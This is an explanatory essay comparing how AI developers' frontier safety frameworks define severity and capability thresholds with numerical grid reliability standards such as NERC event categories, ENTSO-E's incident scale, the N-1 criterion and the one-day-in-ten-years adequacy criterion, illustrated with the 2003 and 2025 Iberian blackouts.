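# Numerical severity thresholds for AI risk tiers, compared with power grid reliability standards

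## What a severity threshold is, on power grids and for AI

A severity threshold is a stated amount of harm above which a rule applies. The amount may be a number of deaths, a sum of money or, on an electric grid, the quantity of power that customers lose. Engineers and regulators have used such thresholds on the North American grid for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have only recently begun to publish comparable policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model could contribute to harm on a large enough scale. These policies mostly describe that scale with adjectives rather than numbers.

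Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "large scale harm" without giving a figure. By contrast, a North American grid planning standard sets a 75-megawatt limit on the customer demand that a utility may in some cases plan to disconnect after a single equipment failure. Whether an AI developer could write its limit the way grid engineers wrote theirs depends on what the 75 megawatts measures, who agreed to it and who can check it, so this section covers the grid first.

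### How a grid works and how it fails

A bulk power grid carries electricity from power stations to towns through high-voltage transmission lines, and local distribution wires take it on to customers. Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generators have to produce it at the instant customers use it. Frequency shows whether supply and demand are balanced, and it should stay at 60 cycles per second, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. The loss of one large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip in frequency from Miami to Toronto.

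Large frequency deviations can damage turbine blades, so the grid has several defenses. The momentum of the spinning turbines slows any fall in frequency, and devices called governors then feed the turbines more steam. If frequency still drops too far, automatic equipment disconnects sets of customers to protect the rest of the system. Engineers call customer demand "load" and deliberate disconnection "load shedding."

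Electricity also spreads over every path open to it, and nobody can direct it with a valve. When a line switches itself off, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may overload and switch off too. This is called a cascade. On August 14, 2003, a hot day of high demand, a generating plant near Cleveland, Ohio, went offline. Power lines sag as they heat up, and one in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, followed by three more. The control-room alarm had failed, and operators spent about an hour and a half trying to understand what was happening while the load moved from line to line. The failures then spread through eight US states and Ontario. The blackout, the largest in North American history, cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load.

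The main safeguard against this is the N-1 criterion. Operators must run the system so that the sudden loss of its most important generator or line leaves everything else within emergency limits. After such a loss, they generally have no more than 30 minutes to restore the grid's ability to survive another. As a last resort, they cut off some customers on purpose, which is called load shedding. In February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas and neighboring areas, the state's grid operator ordered rolling blackouts to prevent a collapse. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, in what FERC calls the largest controlled load shed in US history. Anyone setting a limit on lost load therefore has to specify whether it covers customers whom operators cut off on purpose, customers who lose power in a cascade, or both.

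### How a grid standard becomes binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards. It began as a voluntary council after a 1965 blackout that affected 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, and for four decades utilities followed its guides out of mutual interest and peer pressure. The 2003 blackout led Congress in 2005 to give FERC the power to certify one organization to develop and enforce mandatory standards. The law-journal article *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes this as a novel way of building on industry self-regulation. FERC certified NERC in July 2006.

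By then NERC had submitted 107 standards, largely repackaged from its old voluntary protocols. FERC approved 83 of them in March 2007 and told NERC to supply more information on the other 24.

Anyone directly and materially affected by grid reliability may ask for a new standard. A drafting team, mostly of industry volunteers, writes a text, and NERC posts it for at least 45 days of public comment. The draft then goes to a ballot, where at least 75 percent of the voting pool must take part and two thirds of the weighted vote must be in favor. The weighting balances utilities against other groups, such as large and small electricity users. NERC's board can adopt or reject the result but may not edit it. FERC then decides whether the standard is fair and in the public interest. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can approve one, send it back, or direct NERC to produce one on a particular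 problem. The process typically takes a year or more.

A standard binds every user, owner and operator it applies to once FERC approves it. Six regional bodies carry out audits and spot checks, as FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* describes, and NERC can impose penalties, which FERC may review, change or set aside. Congress did not make blackouts illegal or let NERC set mandatory rules on how much generating capacity a region must have.

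### What an AI developer publishes

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Developers revise their frameworks often. Google has issued four editions since May 2024, and the April 2026 edition was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to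 level 2+* (2026).

These documents, and the arguments about them, mix three kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. Google sets one, with no figure for deaths or dollar losses, at the point where a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

A severity threshold is an amount of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The threshold is the same however likely the event is.

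A risk threshold limits harm and likelihood together. Under US aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this well-known threshold as a model.

An example shows why the last two differ. Suppose a regulator tolerates one event per century that kills 1,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. Ten accidents a year that each kill one person give the same average, but a society may well not regard the two as equivalent. Regulators often deal with this by setting several pairs of severity and likelihood instead of one average. They may also combine limits to form risk tiers. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable,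 and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

For deliberate attacks, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose there are twenty attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and each success does $5 billion of damage. Expected harm is then $1 billion a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 2 percent, expected harm doubles, but the severity of each successful attack stays the same.

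Nobody can yet fill in those terms reliably for AI. They depend on the number of attackers, their skill and the state of society's defenses, while a developer can test only its model. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This approach is sensible, but companies have mostly skipped defining the risk thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and neglect the surrounding threats, which makes it harder for developers to justify or calibrate the safeguards these thresholds trigger.

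A capability threshold depends on an amount of harm, even when the developer never states that amount. Google defines its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. Whoever defines "severe" therefore also decides how capable a model must be before safeguards begin. A fairly weak model may reach the threshold if "severe" means a hundred deaths, but the threshold would be much higher if it means a hundred thousand.

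### What an auditor needs

To decide whether someone has crossed a threshold, an outsider needs a unit, a number, a counting rule, a test method and someone with the power to check. These requirements overlap with the factors FERC uses to judge a proposed standard, which include whether it is unambiguous about what it requires and of whom, whether it rests on sound engineering and data from real incidents, and whether it has an objective measure of compliance.

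The tree-trimming standard that NERC enforces has all five. The unit is the distance between a power line and nearby vegetation, and the number is a minimum clearance. The counting rule limits the standard to high-voltage lines, typically 200 kilovolts and up, and leaves out the local wires that serve homes. Owners test by inspecting their lines at a fixed minimum frequency, and regional auditors can check them. The clearance stands in for the risk of a blackout rather than measuring harm, much as a capability threshold stands in for the risk from a model. It is a credible stand-in because there is a long record of blackouts that began with a line touching a tree.

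The unit used to measure harm can change which of two blackouts counts as worse. The 1965 blackout affected 30 million people, four times as many as the 7.5 million affected by the August 1996 blackout in the western United States. But the 1996 blackout interrupted more power, over 28,000 megawatts compared with a little over 20,000. Megawatts also have the advantage that utilities can read them off their own instruments.

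The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers share no standard quantitative definition of severity. Its own description of large-scale economic damage, "tens of billions of dollars", could mean $20 billion or $90 billion.

Counting rules are the least visible of the five and probably cause the most trouble. Two governments jointly investigated the 2003 blackout, yet estimates of its cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. For AI, one also has to decide what to compare a model with. Google's misuse thresholds count harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Meta, as the Frontier Model Forum described its policy in 2025, looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, do not already make possible. If a model gives an attacker exactly the same help as one already on the market, that help could count in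 full under Google's rule but would not count under Meta's.

A test method allows two people to get the same answer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Google tests for dangerous capabilities with what it calls early warning evaluations, but it acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

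One AI threshold passes this test easily. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into a stricter class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), which anyone with the training records can count. But Koessler and colleagues call computation a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

A utility answers to a regional auditor, NERC and ultimately FERC, while at Google an internal governance function decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

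### The eight cases

The comparison uses four grid cases and four AI cases. The grid cases use numbers for different purposes. Scales for grading disturbances apply to events that have already happened, so they show most simply how a counting rule works. The one-day-in-ten-years criterion limits how often supply may fall short in the future, a frequency that planners can only calculate. The N-1 criterion with its 75-megawatt exception combines a rule about equipment failure with a cap on harm, and FERC and the industry argued over that cap at length.

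Grid security rules are relevant here because they deal with attackers. Most of grid operation involves what FERC calls "readily measured quantities", whereas cyber security depends at least as much on subjective judgment. An AI developer's position is much closer to that of cyber security, and the grid security rules replaced utilities' own assessments with fixed numbers.

The first two AI cases are the definitions of severe harm that companies have written for themselves and the figures for deaths and dollars that legislators have put into statutes. The third is an AI-risk scenario, a $100 billion cyberattack on the US grid. Because the harm is a blackout, we can convert the dollars into megawatts and hours and compare the attack with real outages. The fourth is a proposal for one threshold on AI cyber capability that all developers would share, which is the nearest thing in AI to a NERC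 standard.

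## How grid operators grade blackouts and disturbances

Grid operators grade a disturbance after it has happened, mostly in megawatts and minutes. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, uses a scale from 0 to 3 with one level below it. NERC sorts North American events into five categories. The US Department of Energy lists thresholds above which a utility must alert the government, but does not assign severity levels. All three schemes measure physical effects on the grid and leave out deaths and economic losses.

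### Europe's scale

ENTSO-E first published its scale in 2012 and has rewritten it several times since, according to the editions listed in its *Operations Annual Reports*. The thresholds below come from ENTSO-E's *Incident Classification Scale Methodology* (2025), the October draft of the edition meant for use from January 2026. They apply to continental Europe, where the national grids are synchronized at a single frequency. An operator here means the company that runs a country's or region's high-voltage grid.

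| Level | Load lost in one operator's area | Generation lost in one operator's area within 15 minutes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below scale | none set | 100 to 600 MW | Goes into yearly statistics |
| 0 | up to 1% | 600 to 1,500 MW | Report by the end of the next month |
| 1 | 1 to 10% | 1,500 to 3,000 MW | Same, plus analysis in the annual report |
| 2 | 10 to 50% | over 3,000 MW | Report within a week, then an investigation |
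| 3 (blackout) | over 50%, or no voltage for three minutes | none set | Report within three business days, then an expert panel |

The percentages are shares of the load customers were drawing just before the event. For levels 0 to 2, the disconnection must last at least three minutes. Operators count customers they deliberately cut off because supply has run short, but not those whose contracts allow interruption. They also exclude any loss that is under both 100 megawatts and 5 percent of their load.

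Load and generation are two of ten kinds of criteria. The others cover frequency, voltage, failed lines, breaches of the N-1 criterion, control-room tools, reserves, and parts of the grid that split from the rest. ENTSO-E ranks all the thresholds in a fixed order of priority. Operators report every threshold that an event crosses, and the one with the highest priority determines the event's level.

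For a suspected level 2 or 3 event, a standing ENTSO-E working group has five days from receiving the operator's first data to settle the classification. An expert panel then investigates, led by someone from an operator that the event did not affect. Each affected operator has a seat, and national regulators can join on request. The panel has six months to establish the facts and twelve months to publish a final report on causes. If a level 2 event affected only one operator, that operator leads the investigation.

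ENTSO-E took many of its numbers from European Union law, which defines when a grid is in a normal, alert, emergency or blackout state. Some of these numbers have a clear engineering rationale. In continental Europe, a frequency deviation reaches level 2 when it exceeds 200 millihertz for more than 30 seconds. Automatic reserves have 30 seconds to reach full output, so a longer deviation means they were not enough.

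ENTSO-E's *ICS Methodology* (2025), a summary of the latest changes, explains why other thresholds worked badly in practice. Under the old text, an operator reached level 2 for control-room failures only if it lost all its tools for more than 30 minutes, which in practice could not happen. The new text covers the loss of any tool and its backup, with consequences for another operator. The old frequency bands had upper as well as lower limits, so a deviation that moved between two bands might not last long enough in either to meet the threshold. ENTSO-E removed the upper limits, so time spent in a higher band now also counts toward the lower one. It also replaced the definitions of N-1 violations because operators had found them hard to apply. Work on the revision began in 2022.

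### NERC's event categories

NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) is version 4.0 of a voluntary procedure for learning from failures. The affected company proposes a category for the event, which is then confirmed at a planning meeting with its regional body, if one is held. Most of the criteria are in megawatts. An "island" in the table is a section of the grid that has separated from the rest and is running on its own.

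| Category | Unintended loss of load | Unintended loss of generation | Size of unintended island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none set | a whole station of three or more units, 500 to 1,999 MW | 100 to 999 MW |
| 2 | 300 MW or more for over 15 minutes | none set | 1,000 to 4,999 MW |
| 3 | 2,000 MW or more | 2,000 MW or more | 5,000 to 10,000 MW |
| 4 | 5,001 to 9,999 MW | 5,001 to 9,999 MW | over 10,000 MW |
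| 5 | 10,000 MW or more | 10,000 MW or more | none set |

The lower categories also include events in which few or no customers lose power. A company has a Category 1 event if, for 30 minutes, it cannot monitor or control its grid well enough to make operating decisions. A nuclear plant's loss of its outside power supply is a Category 2 event. As in Europe, each event gets the highest category that fits.

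The companies involved must write a brief report on every qualifying event. For events in Category 3 and above, they must also write a full analysis covering the sequence of events, the causes and the corrective actions, and the regional body can order them to preserve their data. The categories don't cover every kind of event, and NERC encourages companies to report other instructive ones as "category 0."

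These load thresholds count only unintended losses. The Texas rolling blackouts of February 2021 were deliberate, so the customers who lost power would not count, and the event would have to qualify through the generation that was lost. On the European scale, the same disconnections would count directly.

### The federal emergency form

US utilities also file an emergency form, DOE-417 (formerly OE-417), with the Department of Energy. Under its long-standing criteria, a utility must send an alert within one hour if it accidentally loses 300 megawatts or more of firm load (demand that customers have not agreed to have interrupted) for at least 15 minutes. The threshold is 100 megawatts if the utility sheds load deliberately in an emergency. A utility must also send an alert within an hour if it cuts voltage by 3 percent or more across the system or appeals to the public to use less power.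 If more than 50,000 customers lose service for an hour or more, the utility has six hours to report. Each account counts as one customer, whether it serves a household or a factory.

These thresholds are meant to ensure the department learns quickly that something is wrong. A later update can describe how severe it is.

NERC has its own mandatory reporting standard, EOP-004, separate from its voluntary categories. A draft revision (NERC, 2024) gives companies 24 hours to report an event after they recognize that it has crossed a threshold, or until the end of the next business day if that is later. Earlier rules were much vaguer. An older NERC text required a report on the loss of any component that "significantly affects the integrity of interconnected system operations." A report was also generally due if the event led to valuable lessons, which a company could hardly know before it had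 studied the event. This wording is similar to the "severe" and "large scale" of the AI frameworks. In 2009 NERC set up a team to consider merging the standard with a separate one on sabotage, removing references to the Energy Department's form, and eliminating "fill-in-the-blank" parts (NERC, *Reliability Standard EOP-004-2*).

### A share of the system or a fixed number of megawatts

ENTSO-E measures lost load as a share of the operator's system, whereas NERC applies the same megawatt threshold everywhere. The two methods can therefore rank the same two blackouts in opposite order.

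NERC's and ENTSO-E's scales can rank the same two blackouts in opposite order. Just before the blackout of April 2025, customers in Spain were drawing 25,638 megawatts and customers in Portugal 5,900. If Spain alone had lost 12,000 megawatts, or 47 percent of its load, the event would have been Category 5 on NERC's scale but level 2 on ENTSO-E's. If Portugal alone had lost all its load, the event would have been only Category 4 on NERC's scale but level 3, the highest, on ENTSO-E's.

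Percentages are better for identifying when a country has lost its whole grid and must restart it from nothing, however small the country is. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that an 18-member panel had finished investigating a blackout in North Macedonia, whose total demand would probably not reach NERC's 2,000-megawatt threshold for Category 3. Absolute figures are better for judging how much electricity people went without.

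Both organizations combine fixed thresholds with adjustments for the grid concerned. A lost power station affects the whole connected area, so ENTSO-E uses fixed megawatts for generation. Level 2 requires a loss of more than 3,000 megawatts on the continent, but only 800 in the much smaller Irish system. NERC similarly makes an allowance for Texas, which has its own grid and where losing 1,400 megawatts of generation is enough for Category 1.

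The percentage thresholds can understate local blackouts. The EU DSO Entity, which represents local power distribution companies, pointed out that a national operator could lose 9 percent of its load, a level 1 event, while one local company lost all of its supply. It also argued that rooftop panels and other local generators hide part of customers' real demand from the national operator. It wanted level 2 to start at 5 percent instead of 10. The working group rejected this change in ENTSO-E's *Response to Comments Received* (2025), saying that a 5 percent loss is significant but not extensive enough to matter for the wider region, and that an operator can deal with lost load fairly easily by reducing generation.

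That approach suits a scale meant to show how close the interconnected grid came to collapse, but it is much less useful for judging how badly the public fared. Operators record the energy they failed to deliver, and ENTSO-E adds it up each year, but it has no effect on an event's level. A blackout on a mild spring afternoon gets the same level as one in a deadly freeze, and once a grid has collapsed, the level is the same whether power returns in one hour or in sixteen.

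### The Iberian blackout on all three scales

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. They lost all their load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Power Peak Digest also reports a loss of 7 megawatts in France. Power returned after about twelve hours in Portugal and almost sixteen in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power. The North American blackout of 2003 affected about as many people but cut off roughly twice as much load.

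The blackout was level 3 on the European scale because both countries lost far more than half their load. Under NERC's load criterion, the combined loss of 31,500 megawatts would be Category 5, at about three times the threshold. On the American emergency form, the worst European blackout in over twenty years would have required an alert within one hour, the same deadline as for an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts lasting 15 minutes, which a fault in one city could cause.

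The level 3 classification obliged ENTSO-E to set up an expert panel, which it did on May 12. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 members, two chairs from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, and sixteen meetings. The panel published its factual report on October 3, 2025 and its final report on March 20, 2026, meeting both deadlines.

The panel found no single cause. Voltage rose out of control, which had never before led to a blackout in Europe. ENTSO-E's press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give the sequence. At 12:32:57 a transformer tripped in Granada, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. About twenty seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 across several provinces. These plants had been holding voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and made more plants disconnect to protect themselves. By 12:33:21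 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic load shedding started, but it protects against falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it reduces the load on the lines.

Several weaknesses had left the grid little margin against high voltage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, though generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. Many wind and solar plants were on a setting that did not respond to voltage. Some conventional plants did less to control voltage than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of it was connected. Earlier that day, they had damped oscillations in power flow with measures that also raised voltage.

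Some evidence suggests that the Spanish grid met the N-1 criterion before the blackout of 28 April 2025. Red Eléctrica (2025), the grid's operator, said in June 2025 that the cumulative circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion," meaning that the grid faced several losses at once. Modern Power Systems, summarizing the factual report, notes that at 12:32:00 voltage was below 420 kilovolts and there were no notable oscillations. The final report's summary of the thresholds crossed that day, which a legal blog reproduces in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), mentions no N-1 violation.

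This is less conclusive than it seems, because Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in the answer and an N-1 problem involving voltage might not appear under the N-1 heading. The 2025 draft of the scale puts such cases under voltage, where the thresholds have minimum durations. In Spain, voltage stayed more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, short of the 30-second threshold, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count as a voltage violation. The frequency collapse was also too brief to rise above the lowest level, and the morning's oscillations crossed no threshold. The scale therefore gave no warning before the first generators tripped at 12:32.

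### Who does the grading

In all three schemes, operators supply the data for their own grades, much as AI incident laws rely on developers to report on themselves. In Europe, operators also nominate most members of the working group that confirms the grade. Five organizations commented on ENTSO-E's draft in autumn 2025, during the Iberian investigation, and ENTSO-E published its answers that December.

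The sharpest dispute was about the expert panel. The Spanish electricity companies' association, aelec, objected that Red Eléctrica had a seat although it was potentially responsible for the blackout. It wanted independent experts to lead such inquiries and affected operators only to supply data. Eurelectric, the European industry association, also called for separating grid operation from investigation. ENTSO-E replied that an affected operator knows its system as nobody else can, that it does not run the investigation, and that regulators also sit on the panel. It added a sentence requiring investigations to be impartial but did not change who sits on the panel. Aelec is hardly neutral, since its members own power plants and the panel went on to find fault with how generators had behaved, but its argument would apply equally to those members.

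The ASB group of companies complained that national operators often share data late or incompletely, and that the scale is "practically voluntary" because the deadlines cannot be enforced. ENTSO-E answered that operators are legally required to report. The French power company EDF proposed fines for anyone who withholds data from an investigation. ENTSO-E agreed that the reporting duties need effective enforcement but said that only national regulators can impose penalties, so ASB's complaint largely stands.

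Aelec asked ENTSO-E to extend level 1 to anything national rules define as an alert state. ENTSO-E rightly refused, because operators could then report under different criteria and the yearly comparison would lose its value.

ENTSO-E's weakest answer was on near misses. Aelec wanted every investigation to begin with similar past events that had been too small for any level, and it wanted operators' real-time warnings to one another made public. ENTSO-E rejected both requests, saying the real-time data is confidential for security reasons, which addresses only the second. The new edition does add some statistics on minor events, and EDF welcomed them as a way to spot recurring risks. But even the lowest level for high voltage on the main grid requires five minutes above the limit. If a spike like the one in Spain lasted 16 seconds and then subsided without tripping anything, no operator would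 have to record it as a voltage violation.

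## The one-day-in-ten-years criterion

Planners who decide how many power stations a region needs have to limit shortages before they happen. Across most of North America the limit is one day in ten years, meaning a region should have enough capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day per decade, on average. Engineers call this part of reliability "resource adequacy." It has little to do with failures like the one in Spain in April 2025, which was a voltage problem rather than a lack of power stations.

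The criterion affects a great deal of spending. Planners convert it into a reserve margin, the spare capacity above expected peak demand, which affects when old plants can retire and how many new ones must replace them. Yet no national rule requires anyone to meet the criterion. Stenclik (2024) points out in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* that the one NERC standard that mentions the figure requires planners to calculate the margin that would satisfy it, but doesn't require anyone to build that much capacity.

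### How a simulation produces the number

The criterion uses the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days in a period on which supply falls short of demand. A day counts once whether the shortage lasts fifteen minutes or 24 hours. Expected unserved energy (EUE) is the expected amount of electricity, in megawatt-hours, that customers demand but do not receive in a period.

Planners cannot determine either quantity from a grid's record, so they use simulation. If shortage days occur independently, a grid that exactly meets the criterion has more than a one-in-three chance of going ten years without one. A grid with twice the risk still has about a one-in-seven chance. Ten years without a shortage is therefore weak evidence that a grid meets the criterion.

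They begin with a year of real weather, which gives them hourly demand and the output of wind and solar plants. A computer then draws random breakdowns for the power stations and compares supply with demand in every hour of the year. It records each hour that comes up short and by how much. Planners repeat this for many weather years and many sets of breakdowns until they have thousands of simulated years, and then they take averages. With N simulated years:

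LOLE = (1/N) × Σᵢ Dᵢ

EUE = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, Lᵢₜ − Cᵢₜ)

Dᵢ is the number of days with a shortage in simulated year i. Lᵢₜ is demand in hour t of that year and Cᵢₜ is the available supply. Both are in megawatts, so the gap in each hour has the same numerical value in megawatt-hours.

Suppose a simulation of 10,000 years produces 1,000 shortage days. On each, supply falls short by 500 megawatts in one hour, 800 in the next and 300 in the third. LOLE is 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.1 days a year, which just meets the criterion. Each shortage day leaves 1,600 megawatt-hours undelivered, so EUE is 160 megawatt-hours a year. If LOLE is above 0.1, planners add capacity to the model and run it again until LOLE falls to 0.1. The final capacity sets the reserve margin.

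The criterion depends on the definition of a shortage, which varies between studies. Some count only hours in which customers lose power. Others also count hours in which operators would have to take emergency steps, such as calling on expensive backup plants, so the same grid will score worse under the second definition.

### Where the ten years came from

Engineers discussed probability methods for power supply as early as the 1930s. In 1947 Calabrese, an engineer at the utility Consolidated Edison, published one of the first papers to calculate what became LOLE. He counted the days on which the day's highest demand would exceed available capacity, so his result was in days. He also described the result loosely, at one point as a fraction of time. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021) traces decades of later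 confusion to descriptions like this.

In 1950 Calabrese suggested that one day in about fifty years, not one day in ten, would be satisfactory if operators first lowered the voltage, which reduces demand a little. He estimated that this was roughly the same as one day in 5.6 years without the voltage reduction. The same grid could therefore have two scores that differ by a factor of about nine, depending only on whether they count shortages that operators could cover by lowering the voltage. He added that the right value depended on local conditions.

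The industry settled on a target of one day in ten years over the course of the 1960s. Early writers had said that each utility should choose its own target based on its tolerance for risk and the costs and benefits of avoiding shortages. Later planners mostly took the one-day-in-ten-years target as given.

Explanations of why the criterion lasted are partly guesswork, because hardly anyone wrote down the reasons for choosing it. Stenclik cites a 2011 study by Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, who thought it survived partly because customers rarely complain about the reliability it gives them. That is weak support for the number, because customers would be just as quiet if they were paying for too much capacity, with the cost spread thinly over everyone's bills. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (2023), a group of large power users, thinks it likely that utilities favored a strict criterion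 because it justified building plants on which regulators then let them earn a return. The group has a financial interest in this argument, since its members would pay for those plants.

### One day is not 24 hours

Once computers could simulate every hour, planners began to count shortage hours as well as shortage days. Many converted the old criterion of one day in ten years to 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year.

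Stephen and colleagues, writing for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, explain that this is wrong because LOLE counts the periods in which a shortage occurs, so its units cannot be converted like those of a length of time. They call a day with at least one short hour an event-day and a short hour an event-hour. A grid that meets the original criterion has one event-day in ten years, which contains between one and 24 event-hours. A grid that meets the converted version may have 24 event-hours, which could fall on 24 different days. The two criteria agree only if every shortage lasts a full day; otherwise the hourly version is laxer.

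The gap is large for shortages of ordinary length. If each shortage lasts three hours, a limit of 2.4 event-hours a year allows eight event-days per decade instead of one. There is no general conversion factor, because the conversion depends on how long shortages last on a given grid.

Counting events gives yet another measure. A shortage from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. is one event, but it covers two event-days and four event-hours. Two short shortages on the same afternoon are two events but one event-day. The working group does not prefer any of these units and asks only that a study state which one it used. It also calls the one-day-in-ten-years criterion arbitrary and sees nothing inherently wrong with a target of 2.4 hours per year, as long as nobody presents it as the same standard converted to hours.

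Great Britain limits shortages to three hours a year, as do Belgium, France and Poland, while Portugal allows five and Ireland eight. If shortages last three hours, Great Britain allows one every year and the North American criterion allows one every ten years, although three hours a year can sound much the same as a day per decade. Stenclik likewise puts the North American criterion at about ten times as strict as some European ones. Comparing these targets shows little about how often people lose power, especially if planners in different countries count different things as a shortage.

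The length of the simulation step can also matter. British planners simulate half-hours, so a limit of "three" could mean three hours or six half-hours that contain a shortage. Stephen and colleagues expect the difference to be small where a typical shortage lasts more than an hour, but they advise against the practice.

### Two grids with the same score

Even when everyone uses the same unit, the criterion has a deeper problem, which is that it doesn't measure how large or how long a shortage is. Two grids could each expect one shortage day in ten years, with supply falling 100 megawatts short for one hour on grid A and 20,000 megawatts short for twelve hours on grid B.

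| Measure | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lost per shortage | 100 MWh | 240,000 MWh |
| LOLE | 0.1 days a year | 0.1 days a year |
| Expected shortage hours | 0.1 a year | 1.2 a year |
| EUE | 10 MWh a year | 24,000 MWh a year |

Both grids meet the criterion exactly, although grid B fails to deliver 2,400 times as much energy as the other. A limit in hours would not distinguish them either, because both are within the converted limit of 2.4 hours a year and Great Britain's limit of three. Expected unserved energy (EUE) does distinguish them.

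The industrial consumers' group also pointed out that a grid with one disaster per decade on the scale of the February 2021 Texas blackout would meet the criterion, while a grid with two ten-minute outages per decade, each affecting ten customers, would not.

Planners accepted this for a long time because shortages used to be similar. Most came on hot afternoons or cold evenings when several plants happened to break down, so the number of shortage days was a fair guide to the amount of energy lost. That link has weakened because batteries can cover many of the short shortages, and those that remain tend to be longer. Bad weather can also disable many sources at once, as when a cold snap raises demand while it restricts gas supplies, ices up wind turbines and covers solar panels with snow.

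The way operators use batteries can also change how long a shortage lasts without changing how much energy customers lose. Stenclik describes a shortage in which batteries can supply 6 megawatt-hours and customers go without another 14. The shortage lasts five hours if operators discharge the batteries as soon as it begins, and four if they aim to make it as short as possible. In both cases it peaks at 4 megawatts. If they aim to keep it shallow, it lasts eight hours but never exceeds 2 megawatts. A limit on shortage hours would favor the four-hour shortage, although many customers might prefer a mild shortage to a deep one.

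Like an average of deaths per year, EUE also fails to distinguish one disaster from many small accidents. Grid B's 24,000 megawatt-hours a year could also come from forty shortages a year of 600 megawatt-hours each. The damage from an outage grows faster than its length and size, so EUE understates the harm from rare disasters. Australia nonetheless uses EUE as its criterion, with a limit of 0.002 percent of annual demand. A grid that delivers 100 million megawatt-hours a year may therefore have an EUE of up to 2,000 megawatt-hours. Grid B would exceed the limit unless it served at least 1.2 billion megawatt-hours a year.

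### What a lost megawatt-hour is worth

Many economists would drop the fixed number and ask how much reliability is worth buying. The answer depends on the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of electricity, and the cost of new entry, which is the yearly cost of building and maintaining one more megawatt of capacity, typically a new gas turbine.

Suppose the extra megawatt costs $60,000 a year and the value of lost load is $20,000 per megawatt-hour. In each hour of shortage, the extra megawatt saves one megawatt-hour, worth $20,000. It pays for itself if there are at least three such hours a year, and a region should keep building until the expected number of shortage hours falls to three:

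Best number of shortage hours a year = cost of new entry ÷ value of lost load

The European Union has required its member states to use this approach since 2019, with prices that reflect their own circumstances, so their limits differ. If shortages last three hours, the North American criterion of one day in ten years comes to 0.3 hours a year. Under the same formula and with the same turbine, that limit makes sense only if customers value a lost megawatt-hour at $200,000, ten times the figure assumed above.

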